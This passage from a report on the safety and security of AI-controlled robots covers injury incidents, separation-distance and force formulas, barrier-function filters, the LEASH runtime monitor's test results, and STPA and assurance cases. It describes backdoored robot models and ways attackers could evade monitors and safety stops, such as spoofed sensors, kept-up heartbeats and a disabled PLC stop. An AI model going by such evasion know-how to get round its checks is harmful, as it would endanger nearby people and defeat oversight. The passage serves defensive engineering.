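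There is much less public evidence about injuries from AI-controlled robots. In June 2026, the Slovak newspaper article *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) reported that a robot, apparently Unitree's G1 humanoid, had kicked a small child in the stomach in front of other children and adults. No official finding on the cause has come to light. A software error, an operator's mistake or a stranger's command could each explain the kick. Laflamme later discovered that a stranger could take over a G1, which makes the last explanation possible but does not show that it happened. Whatever the cause, no safety function kept the moving robot away from the child.

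### Attacks on AI-controlled machines

In May 2024 intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in several US cities. Australia's ABC News reported that the intruders shouted racist abuse through the speakers and that one vacuum chased its owner's dog. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services. The intruders gave the commands themselves, so the attack did not depend on a wrong decision by the vacuums' AI. The main physical safeguard was that a vacuum is light and slow, and the same access to a heavier machine could have injured someone.

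In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in robots including Shark vacuums, Unitree's G1 and the Vision 60, but these disclosures did not come from attacks on users. Modern Robotics & A.I. judged in December that the practical risk to most British households was small. Other alarming reports concern laboratory work, such as the planted backdoor described in DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did attack real organisations, but the known harm was digital.

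A German case from October 2026 is harder to classify. According to Slashdot's *Police Seize Robot that Sexually Assaulted Teen Girl* (2026), which cites the Associated Press, police opened a sexual harassment investigation after an incident involving a robot. There is no public evidence that anyone hacked it. If its rightful operator deliberately used it to assault someone, that would be a crime but not an attack on the robot's security, and replacing its passwords would not have prevented it.

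### Security failures among other causes

Hoffmann's study drew on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. She identified six ways AI leads to harm. This report adds the Cruise collision to her examples.

| Mechanism | How harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | An autonomous weapon |
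| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Criminals use a chatbot to write malicious software |
| Attack on the system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | In an experiment, researchers found they could make a Tesla veer towards oncoming traffic |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | The Cruise taxi pulls over with a pedestrian underneath |
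| Failure of human oversight | A person does not catch or correct the problem | A driver reacts too late |
| Integration harm | A working system has a bad effect in its setting | A gunfire detector in Chicago diverts police and slows their response to emergency calls |

Hoffmann then classified 200 randomly chosen incidents. She linked 89 of them (44.5%) to AI failure, by far the largest group. Given the sample size, the true share in the database is probably between 38% and 51%. Most recorded attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and did no real-world harm. Attacks outside experiments were often jailbreaks of chatbots.

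These results suggest that making AI more reliable would prevent more of the recorded harm than making it more secure. They are less informative about injuries, because the database also includes biased decisions, fake images and false arrests. They also exclude the supermarket freezers, whose controllers involved no AI.

An attack can also be put in the wrong category. Hoffmann's attack category covers only attacks on systems already in use, because those were the relevant incidents in the database. If someone had poisoned a robot's training data and the robot later hit a worker, the accident would look like an AI failure until an investigator found the backdoor. Hoffmann notes that several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, but the person classifying it can record only the causes that someone has discovered.

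### Is the risk small?

There may be no confirmed injuries because attackers have little reason to target AI-controlled machines. Criminals can make money from stolen data or blackmail without injuring anyone. Attackers who want to cause damage have easier targets. For example, they can use a default password to ruin the food in a freezer, without understanding a model or producing a trigger at the right moment.

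Safety functions may also stop attacks before they do harm. The alarms at the blood service did so, and the shutdown system at the plant in the Middle East halted operations even while intruders were tampering with it.

But these arguments apply less to saboteurs, whose goal is to cause damage. The attacks in Bloomberg's investigation suggest that some groups are willing to do so, and TRITON shows that attackers may target the safety function itself. If robots are protected today because attackers have easier targets, that protection will weaken as companies secure their older equipment and use more robots.

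### Or do attacks go unrecognised?

The other explanation is that attacks have already contributed to injuries without anyone recognising them. Staff did not discover TRITON after the first stoppage because they accepted that the cause was mechanical. If the attackers had not tripped the safety systems again, the investigation might never have happened. In late August 2026, US military investigators began looking into refrigeration failures at six or more shops on bases. Canelakes reports that the Pentagon treated the failures as a suspected hack after the French attack, but there is still no public finding.

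A company may not fully report an accident even when the accident is widely known. By the morning of 3 October 2023, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. At most of that day's meetings with officials, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. The motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Journalists saw a video that ended before the taxi hit her. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors had hired, found no evidence that staff meant to mislead regulators, but criticised the decision to rely on the video to show what had happened.

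The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, so an entry based on the first news reports would have omitted the dragging. Hoffmann warns that press coverage also favours dramatic incidents and those connected with current debates, so the press may never report a crushed finger in a warehouse.

Missing records could also hide an attack. Koopman could reconstruct the Cruise taxi's collision to a fraction of a second because the taxi recorded its surroundings, speed and commands. If a robot keeps no record of who sent a command, or overwrites that record after a day, an investigator cannot distinguish a forged command from a software error. Backdoors are even harder to find, especially if they can be switched off.

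General-purpose models have also controlled robots for only a short time. Those robots have worked few hours near people, so even a substantial risk per hour would probably have caused few injuries so far.

Serious injuries are hard to conceal, so there are unlikely to be many unknown victims. More plausibly, attacks caused some known accidents that were attributed to something else. Investigating known accidents better is therefore more useful than searching for news reports again.

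### Data that would settle it

Investigators could examine a random sample of injuries involving AI-controlled machines and check each for signs of an attack. If they find none in n injuries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of injuries caused by attacks, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 injuries with no sign of an attack, they could conclude with 95% confidence that attacks caused at most about 1% of such injuries.

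That calculation assumes that every investigation would detect an attack if there had been one. If only one in ten has good enough records, investigators learn a tenth as much from each injury, and the limit rises to about 10%. To detect attacks more reliably, they would need the sensor data, the commands with their senders, and a copy of the model's weights from the time of the accident. They would also need to test the weights for backdoors, which existing methods can do only in part.

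Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting that includes details of the AI system involved. Reports would cover near misses as well as injuries. Companies would also have to publish how many hours their machines had worked near people, because ten injuries in ten million hours would indicate a much lower risk than ten in 10,000 hours.

Records of failed attacks would show why injuries are rare. If companies see many attempts that their safety functions stop, those functions are preventing injuries, and removing one to save money would be dangerous. If they see hardly any attempts despite good monitoring, attackers are not yet interested, and the lack of injuries is weak evidence of how well the machines would withstand an attack.

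## Limits that hold when the model is wrong

A robot can work safely with a mistaken or corrupted model if something else limits what its motors can do. In the warehouse example, the laser scanner should have provided that limit, and it failed only because an update could shorten its protective zone. Such a limit works the same way whether a dangerous movement results from a poisoned demonstration, a misleading sign, a forged command or an accidental error. It depends on a few measurements, mainly speed, force and distance, and on how well the designers protect the limit.

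### Stops and built-in limits

A worker can stop an industrial robot by pressing the emergency stop, and a sensor can trigger a protective stop when someone comes too close. The simplest stop cuts the motors' power at once and lets the brakes clamp the joints. In a controlled stop, the motors slow the arm before they lose power. A robot can also stand still with its motors on while a safety function checks for movement and cuts the power if it detects any.

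A new edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition and describes new sections on functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. These limits matter because a faster or more heavily loaded robot takes longer to stop and could overrun the zone its designers calculated.

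For all but the smallest robots, the standard requires safety functions of performance level d or safety integrity level 2. Both allow less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation on average. That figure covers equipment faults and doesn't account for someone logging in and switching the function off.

The requirement is lower for a robot arm that weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg bag) and moves at 250 millimetres per second or less. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so such an arm carries at most 0.31 joules. A 200 kg warehouse robot moving at two metres per second carries 400 joules, almost 1,300 times as much. Limits are hardest to tamper with when they are built into the hardware, for example by using motors and gears that cannot move the arm faster than 250 millimetres per second, whatever the software commands.

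### The separation distance

Most industrial arms are too heavy and fast for that, so they have to stop before they reach anyone. In speed and separation monitoring, engineers calculate the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop in time, and a sensor triggers a stop when someone comes closer. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people:

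S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is how far the person moves before the robot stops. Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z combines the allowances for error in measuring the person's position and the robot's.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the standard on complete robot installations, absorbed most of the 2016 specification. *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), a preview from Slovakia's standards office, ÚNMS SR, lists separation distance under Annex L. That annex is normative, so an installation that relies on this method has to follow it to conform. The example below uses the 2016 formula, but a designer should take the terms and values for a real installation from Annex L.

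Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the 2016 specification assumes when nobody measures it. The robot approaches at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and stops in another 0.3 seconds. If it brakes steadily, it averages half its starting speed while braking.

| Contribution | Calculation | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
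| Person's movement | 1.6 × (reaction + stopping time) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × reaction time | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and measurement error | Fixed allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Separation distance** | | **1.09 m** | **1.61 m** |

The last column shows the effect of a hidden delay of 0.2 seconds. An update that adds a processing step or an intruder who floods the network with traffic could cause it. A monitor still set to 1.09 metres would then trigger the stop 0.52 metres too late. Even if the 0.20-metre allowance proved unnecessary, the robot would be moving at about 0.57 metres per second when it reached the person.

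Nobody has changed a setting in this example, so comparing the robot's settings with the approved ones would show no difference. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the reaction times in the formula must include worst-case software execution times and allow for hardware faults. Designers can also time-stamp every sensor reading and have the robot stop if a reading is more than 0.1 seconds old.

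The assumed speed of the person also has a large effect. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses values for a small arm that moves at 0.3 metres per second near a hand moving at 0.8 metres per second. With steady braking, those values give a separation distance of about 0.35 metres. If the hand moved at 1.6 metres per second, the same arm would need about 0.53 metres.

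A robot that stops whenever someone walks past gets little done, so *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the formula to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. If the robot in the table brakes equally hard at every speed, it may approach at up to 0.65 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away and up to 0.23 metres per second at 0.5 metres, and it must have stopped by 0.36 metres.

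*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule for a laser scanner with two fields. The robot runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows when someone enters it in proportion to how far they have crossed it, and stops when they enter the inner field. If the inner field ended at 1.09 metres and the outer one at 2.09, the robot would run at half speed with a person 1.59 metres away.

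### Limits on force

Some jobs require contact, or at least have to allow for it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, but only slowly enough that the impact stays below a limit for the part of the body it could hit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* treats that part of the body as a spring. If F is the largest permitted force and k the stiffness of the spring, the permitted energy is F²/2k, which gives a speed limit of

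v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ

Here mᵣ is the effective mass of the robot and mₕ that of the body part. With F = 140 newtons, k = 25,000 newtons per metre, a 10 kg robot and a 40 kg torso, μ is 8 kg and the limit is 0.31 metres per second.

If the robot is actually moving 40 kg because it carries a load missing from its settings, μ is 20 kg and the correct limit is 0.20 metres per second. At 0.31 metres per second, the robot would hit with two and a half times the permitted energy. An intruder could cause the same error by editing the load setting, without touching anything labelled as a speed limit.

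These limits are also set for blunt contact. A knife can cut with very little force, so a force limit would probably not have protected a real hand from the robot in the MuTRAP demonstration. That robot needed a limit on where it could move the knife.

### A filter that changes as little as possible

Engineers can write such limits as a barrier condition. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and h(x) a safety margin, such as the distance to a person minus the shortest distance allowed. The condition has two parts:

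h(x) ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Under the first part, the margin must never become negative. The second part limits how fast the margin may shrink, using a positive number α that the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, a margin of 0.5 metres may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres by at most 0.2 metres per second. At zero, the margin may not shrink at all. If the robot always satisfies the second part, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts positive stays positive.

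A filter between the model and the motors can enforce this condition. It replaces any command that violates the condition with the closest command that satisfies it, and passes all other commands through unchanged.

Suppose a model commands an arm to move at 1.0 metre per second towards a person who is standing still, and at 0.4 metres per second sideways. The margin is 0.3 metres and α is 2, so the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. The filter reduces the approach to that speed and does not change the sideways movement. It does not depend on why the model issued the command, so it works equally well against a backdoor and an ordinary error.

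Parma, Tonola and colleagues built filters of this kind for a UR10e, a common industrial arm (*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). Their margin is how close the arm and the person would get if the arm braked now, minus a fixed minimum distance. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, a radar checks the position, and the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second. If no command satisfies the condition, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

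In the comparison, each controller responded to recorded human movements. In 15,000 seconds of simulation, an arm with the standard industrial slow-down rule completed 41 laps of its task, at an average of 15% of the planned speed. An arm with a simple barrier filter completed 994 laps, but the filter let it swerve far from its path, where it could hit something else. A second filter could also slow the arm and limited how far it strayed. This filter cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm.

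Productivity affects safety because an owner whose robot keeps stopping will be tempted to shorten the safety distance. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the measured positions and the assumed braking strength are correct. Parma and colleagues also ran their software on an ordinary Ubuntu computer, where an intruder could change α or the minimum distance.

*LEAP* (2026) describes a stricter check on plans. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 writes a plan for a robot, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, must accept the plan before the robot moves. The agent has no command for setting a joint position directly, but it supplies the assumptions about the surroundings that the check relies on. If a false label led the agent to treat a cup as empty, Lean could accept a plan that was correct for an empty cup.

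### A simple controller in reserve

Nobody can prove that a vision-language-action model with billions of weights will behave safely in every situation, but proving that a small program will brake correctly is much easier. Engineers can therefore use runtime assurance, in which the complex model drives under normal conditions and a simple, verified controller takes over when the vehicle gets too close to a safety limit.

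Deciding when to switch is difficult. The simple controller must take over while it can still succeed, which for the robot in the table means when the person is 1.09 metres away. Switching much earlier is safe, but the model then rarely finishes a job.

Where a check sits also matters, because forged commands can bypass the model. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, puts its last limits close to the motors, where they apply to every command. Depending on the limit, the system rejects a command, reduces it to a permitted value or replaces it with a safe halt. These limits stay active if the software or network above them fails.

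A separate watchdog in PhyAgentOS monitors heartbeats, which are regular signals from the robot's main programs. A missing heartbeat means that a program has crashed or lost its connection. The watchdog does not detect intruders, because a program under an intruder's control can keep sending heartbeats.

A check may also lack the evidence it needs. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a monitor that reports "unknown" in such cases instead of guessing. For physical limits, a robot should treat "unknown" as unsafe, because otherwise an attacker could disable the limit by covering a camera.

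### LEASH

Distance and force limits cannot show that a bowl contains water or that a child owns the lunchbox. PROTEA addressed such dangers by checking written plans. LEASH, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, is a runtime monitor that checks a planner's actions against current camera images. (A runtime monitor checks each proposed action and can change or block it.)

LEASH has three checks, called gates. The task gate receives the instruction and the images before planning starts and can reject the whole task. The action gate then examines each movement or skill the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the arm pours, because the scene may have changed since the skill began.

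All three gates use Jev, a fast model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The task and action gates block anything that scores 0.5 or less, and the commit gate uses a threshold of 0.3. After the action or commit gate blocks something, the planner receives new images and must propose something else or give up. It also receives the 13 safety rules that the gates apply, such as keeping open drinks away from electronics.

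| Model | Harmful runs in simulation, without → with LEASH | Harmful runs on real arm, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not run | 3 → 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not run | 10 → 5 of 13 |

Five of the six models controlled the physical arm, and four of them caused no observed harm there with LEASH. Each of these four handled 11 of the 13 tasks safely (84.6%), but carried out the full instruction in four of those 11. In the other seven, the model correctly refused a harmful request (three tasks), stopped when a hand appeared (two), or refused to serve a food after an allergy warning (two). None of the four models completed either of the tasks that involved working around a mannequin's hand or bringing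 it a knife.

Across the four models, harmful runs fell from 12 in 52 to none, which is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for any one model is weaker, because 13 runs without harm are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true harm rate of up to about 21%.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the gates without the safety rules, and judging by their logs, the rules seem to have provided much of the protection. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had read the rules, refused the rest.

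A planner with a backdoor might ignore those rules, leaving only the gates. The team did not test such a planner, but it did test models that followed the rules poorly. The action gate let through 25 to 33 of GPT-6 Luna's unsafe actions, depending on which model ran the gate, and 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's. Gemini's harm rate for sudden hazards was 17.8% without LEASH and 20% with it. The evidence that a monitor like LEASH can contain a hostile planner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can correct a cooperative one.

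LEASH's speed also limits its use. It can stop a phone from going into water, but a scanner still has to protect someone who steps in front of a moving arm. A call to Jev takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 to 3.2 metres. In the team's tests with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the whole system added only 1.7% to job time because the planners needed about four minutes. GPT-6 Luna made more accurate decisions as a gate, raising GPT-6 Astra's safe success rate in simulation from 80.8% to 88.4%, but each review took about 12 seconds.

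### Deceived sensors and changed settings

A distance limit works only if the robot measures distance correctly. Feng and colleagues point out that false laser signals can impair a robot's detection of obstacles. If a false signal hides a person, the limit no longer protects them. Smaller errors also reduce the protection. If an attacker makes a scanner overstate every distance by 0.3 metres, a robot set to stop at 1.09 metres will not begin to stop until the person is 0.79 metres away.

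Designers can make deception harder by combining two kinds of sensor, such as a laser scanner and a radar, and stopping the robot if either detects someone. This causes more false stops, because a false detection by either sensor will stop the robot.

An attacker who can edit the safety settings does not need to deceive any sensor. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part for robot manufacturers, covers generating checksums and identifiers for these settings. After maintenance, a technician can detect an accidental change by comparing the robot's checksum with the one from the last safety test. To detect an intruder's changes as well, the technician needs a reference copy that the intruder cannot reach.

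### The MiR safety controller

In 2020, a researcher at the Austrian institute Joanneum Research found that an attacker could disable the protective stop on the MiR100, a wheeled transport robot from Mobile Industrial Robots. A safety PLC, separate from the navigation computer, was supposed to stop the robot when something came too close. According to GCVE's entry for the flaw, CVE-2020-10276, the PLC still had its default password, which anyone could find in a manual.

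With that password, an attacker could load an altered program that disabled the stop, and could also change the laser scanner's settings. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in the record, which covers MiR100 software up to version 2.8.1.1 and nine other robot models from three companies.

According to the record, the tampering is hard to detect before something goes wrong because it does not affect navigation. The robot would keep steering around people, so staff would have good reason to think its safety system worked. They would discover the problem only when navigation failed and the stop did not take over. An attacker who had also corrupted the navigation model could choose when that happened.

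To find such tampering, staff have to test the stop by itself. They could switch off navigation and place a dummy in the protective zone while the robot moves slowly under manual control. A test every morning would expose a disabled stop within a day, unless the attacker's program worked normally during tests. It is better to change the password and protect the PLC's program with a key switch. Staff have to turn the switch back after changing the program, as TRITON showed.

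### What two layers share

The MiR100 had two layers of protection: navigation that avoids people and a programmable logic controller (PLC) that stops the robot. If each of two layers fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose that one password opens both layers, and that in a fraction q of demands an intruder has already used it to disable them. The chance that both fail is then

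q + (1 − q) × 1/10,000

If q is one in 1,000, both layers fail about 11 times in 10,000 demands, which is 11 times as often as before. If q is one in 100, they fail about 101 times in 10,000, and the second layer adds nothing. A third layer with the same password would barely change either figure, because q would stay the same.

Layers can share things other than passwords, such as the update server in the warehouse example. On the Vision 60, the emergency stop travels over the same Wi-Fi network as the commands it should override. LEASH's gates use the same camera images as the planner, so a misleading label could cause errors in both. Under one of LEASH's rules, both treat text in the scene as evidence, not as an instruction. This may help against orders on a sign, but less against a convincing false label.

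To check whether two layers are independent, a designer can list everything an attacker would need to disable each one and look for items that appear on both lists. To remove a shared item, the designer can give a stop button its own wires to the motors' power supply, or give a scanner its own processor with no connection to the update server. These measures cost money and make remote maintenance harder, so manufacturers are tempted to connect everything to one network.

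### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine prevents harm only if the machine is safe when still. An arm that has pinned someone against a table may keep pressing after it stops, so rescuers need a way to move it without power. An arm holding a heavy part must not drop it when the power fails. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires robots to hold their position safely in that case, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

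A humanoid robot may fall over if it loses power, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. Designers can measure the worst-case stopping time but cannot yet certify it. If a stop takes one second longer than they assumed, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.6 metres closer, and the robot may be walking towards them too.

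Little research covers attackers who might trigger such a stop on purpose. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and that cybersecurity received less attention.

On a motorway, an emergency stop can cause the collision it should prevent. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with another car 30 metres behind, and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 45 metres at full speed, and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide because the gap was only 30 metres. If the driverless car had braked at 2 metres per second squared and the driver behind had still braked at 8, the gap would never have fallen below 27 metres.

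A car that brakes gently in its lane still ends up stopped in traffic. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to steer, find a gap and detect anyone in the way, so the backup controller needs much of the perception that may have just failed. This makes the controller more complex and harder to prove correct. Pulling over is also dangerous if the car doesn't detect a person in time, as when a Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

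Attackers can also exploit this by faking an obstacle to make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. Requiring two sensors to agree before any braking would prevent some of these false stops, but an attacker who blinded one sensor could then prevent a necessary stop. A designer could have the car brake gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard only when a second sensor confirms it. A warehouse robot has nothing following it at speed, so a single sensor can trigger a full stop.

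## Arguing and testing that a machine is safe and secure

A scanner, a speed limit and a backup controller protect people only if they work together on the actual machine, in the place where it runs. Before anyone works beside a robot, someone has to decide whether there is enough evidence that they do. Engineers justify that decision through a process called assurance. They list what could go wrong, turn the list into requirements, test whether the machine meets them, and explain why the results are good enough to let it run.

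### Hazards and threats in one analysis

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a study of a robot that assists with breast X-rays, explains that older hazard analysis methods looked for isolated component failures, but many safety problems now arise when components that work correctly interact in unsafe ways. The Cruise taxi, for example, dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision and pulled over, not because a part had broken. The study uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed for such cases.

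The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps. First, the team agrees which losses are unacceptable, such as an injury, and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in worst-case surroundings. "The vehicle gets too close to a person" is a hazard, while "brake failure" is only one possible cause of it. The team restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "the vehicle must not get too close to a person". Second, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. Third, it looks for ways each command could be unsafe. Fourth, it writes scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why the machine might not carry out a safe one.

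According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or lasts too long or not long enough. When identifying unsafe commands, the team ignores existing protections so that nobody can dismiss a danger by assuming a scanner will catch it.

The security extension, STPA-Sec, follows the same steps but looks for vulnerabilities that lead to security incidents. A team can therefore analyze safety and security together, using one list of losses and one diagram, and look for both accidental and deliberate causes when it develops the scenarios. The team can decide what must never happen without first guessing who the attackers are. But because the method is built around commands, the team can overlook data that contains none, such as a training set. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic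 Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) proposes also tracing data through the system, and tries this on a digital car key.

### A robot arm in a welding cell

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-sided cell in which a robot arm carries parts to a spot-welding machine. An operator sits outside and exchanges parts with the arm in a shared hand-over area. The arm must stop when both are using the area and may resume only after the operator has left. The paper also reproduces the security company Trend Micro's list of five kinds of attack on robots. Two of them can injure operators: changing the robot's state, and changing the state that the operator sees.

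The analysis below builds on their cell, but the causes, numbers and owners are illustrative. The loss is an injury to the operator, and the hazard is that the arm moves in the hand-over area while someone is there. A cell controller sends the arm "stop" and "resume" commands based on a signal from a presence sensor. An AI model plans the arm's movements, and a lamp shows whether the arm has stopped.

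| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| No "stop" when the operator reaches in | A dirty sensor misses a hand | An attacker replays an old "area clear" signal |
| "Resume" while the operator is still there | The sensor briefly loses the operator | An attacker forges the command |
| "Stop" arrives too late | A busy network delays it | An attacker floods the network |
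| "Stop" ends too soon | An engineer set the timer too short | An attacker shortens the timer |

The operator also makes decisions in this system. If the lamp wrongly shows that the arm has stopped, the operator may reach in at a dangerous moment, even though every command to the arm was correct. That gives three requirements:

| Requirement | Test | Owner | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a person in the area, the arm stands still within 0.4 seconds, whatever the model or network sends | Insert a dummy hand 1,000 times at random moments while sending conflicting commands | Integrator | Before people enter, and after relevant updates |
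| The controller stops the arm unless sensor signals are authentic and under 0.1 seconds old, and it rejects forged or old "resume" commands | Send forged, replayed and delayed messages | Controller manufacturer | Before delivery |
| The lamp shows "stopped" only when separate motion sensors confirm it | Make the controller report a stop while the arm moves slowly | Operating company | At acceptance, then monthly |

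Each requirement leads back to the hazard, so anyone who wants to waive a failed test can see which injury they are risking.

Safety and security teams often rate the same problem differently. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that security engineers also consider who might attack, what access they have, and losses such as damage to a company's reputation. They describe a framework in which the two teams work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange results and settle conflicts. In the welding cell, the security team might want a login on every control, while the safety team wants anyone to be able to stop the arm. The teams could agree to require a login for restarting the arm but not for stopping it.

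An analysis like this depends heavily on who does it. Language models can help, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and finds that a tampered description of the machine could change the results and that the tool could send out a report with unresolved errors.

### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out why people should believe a claim about a machine. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls its three parts claims, evidence and argument. The main claim for the welding cell might be that the arm will not injure an operator in the hand-over area, even if an intruder is on the plant's network. The supporting claims would be that each of the three requirements holds, that no intruder can change the protective settings, and that together these measures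 cover every way the arm could hurt someone there. Test results are evidence that the requirements hold. The last supporting claim is the hardest to defend, because its evidence is the hazard analysis, which may have missed a hazard.

A defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. For example, the dummy hand may have been easier to detect than a real hand in a dark glove, or an intruder might be able to steal the key that authenticates the sensor's messages. The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the design, or narrow the claim. If the sensor misses dark gloves, the team can replace it or limit the claim to operators in bright sleeves, in which case someone has to make sure operators wear them.

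Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, makes this search for doubts a formal part of the work. The reasoning in a case must rest on established theories, no credible defeater (a reason to doubt the case) may remain, and critics must actively try to break the case. These requirements matter because the people who write a case usually want the machine approved.

Reviewers also need to know what kind of doubt to raise. Zhao gives the example of a safety case for an automated vehicle whose update check an attacker can bypass. Reviewers who think only about accidents may ask whether the hazard analysis is complete without asking for a threat model or evidence that the signature check works. They would then accept the case without examining its most important defeater.

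### AMLAS

A learned model needs a different kind of evidence from ordinary software, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a University of York method for building a safety case for such a model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method's six stages for a car that must recognise stop signs.

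| Stage | What the team does | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Derives the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's | Find signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres |
| Requirements | Translates these into scores for a model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
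| Data | Shows that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Keep separate images for training, internal tests and verification |
| Learning | Justifies how it trained and chose the model | Weigh missed signs against false ones |
| Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not used | Add hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
| Deployment | Tests and monitors the model in the actual system | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

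Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how often its detections are correct, and how accurately it places them.

These numbers make sense only for a particular car. At 30 frames per second, a false-sign rate of 1% would produce 18 false frames a minute, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. The sign detector's safety therefore depends on the software that uses its output, and the York team insists on tracing each requirement back to a hazard of the whole vehicle. AMLAS does not cover the whole vehicle, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes a companion method, SACE, that does so in eight stages.

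The example covers attackers less well. Its robustness requirement includes weather, lighting, and hidden or damaged signs, but not a sticker designed to deceive the model. A model could score above 0.90 on average and still fail whenever that sticker appeared. The method requires testers to collect verification data with an "adversarial mindset", but someone must still decide which attacks to include. A team could also add provenance records to the data stage and signed model files to deployment.

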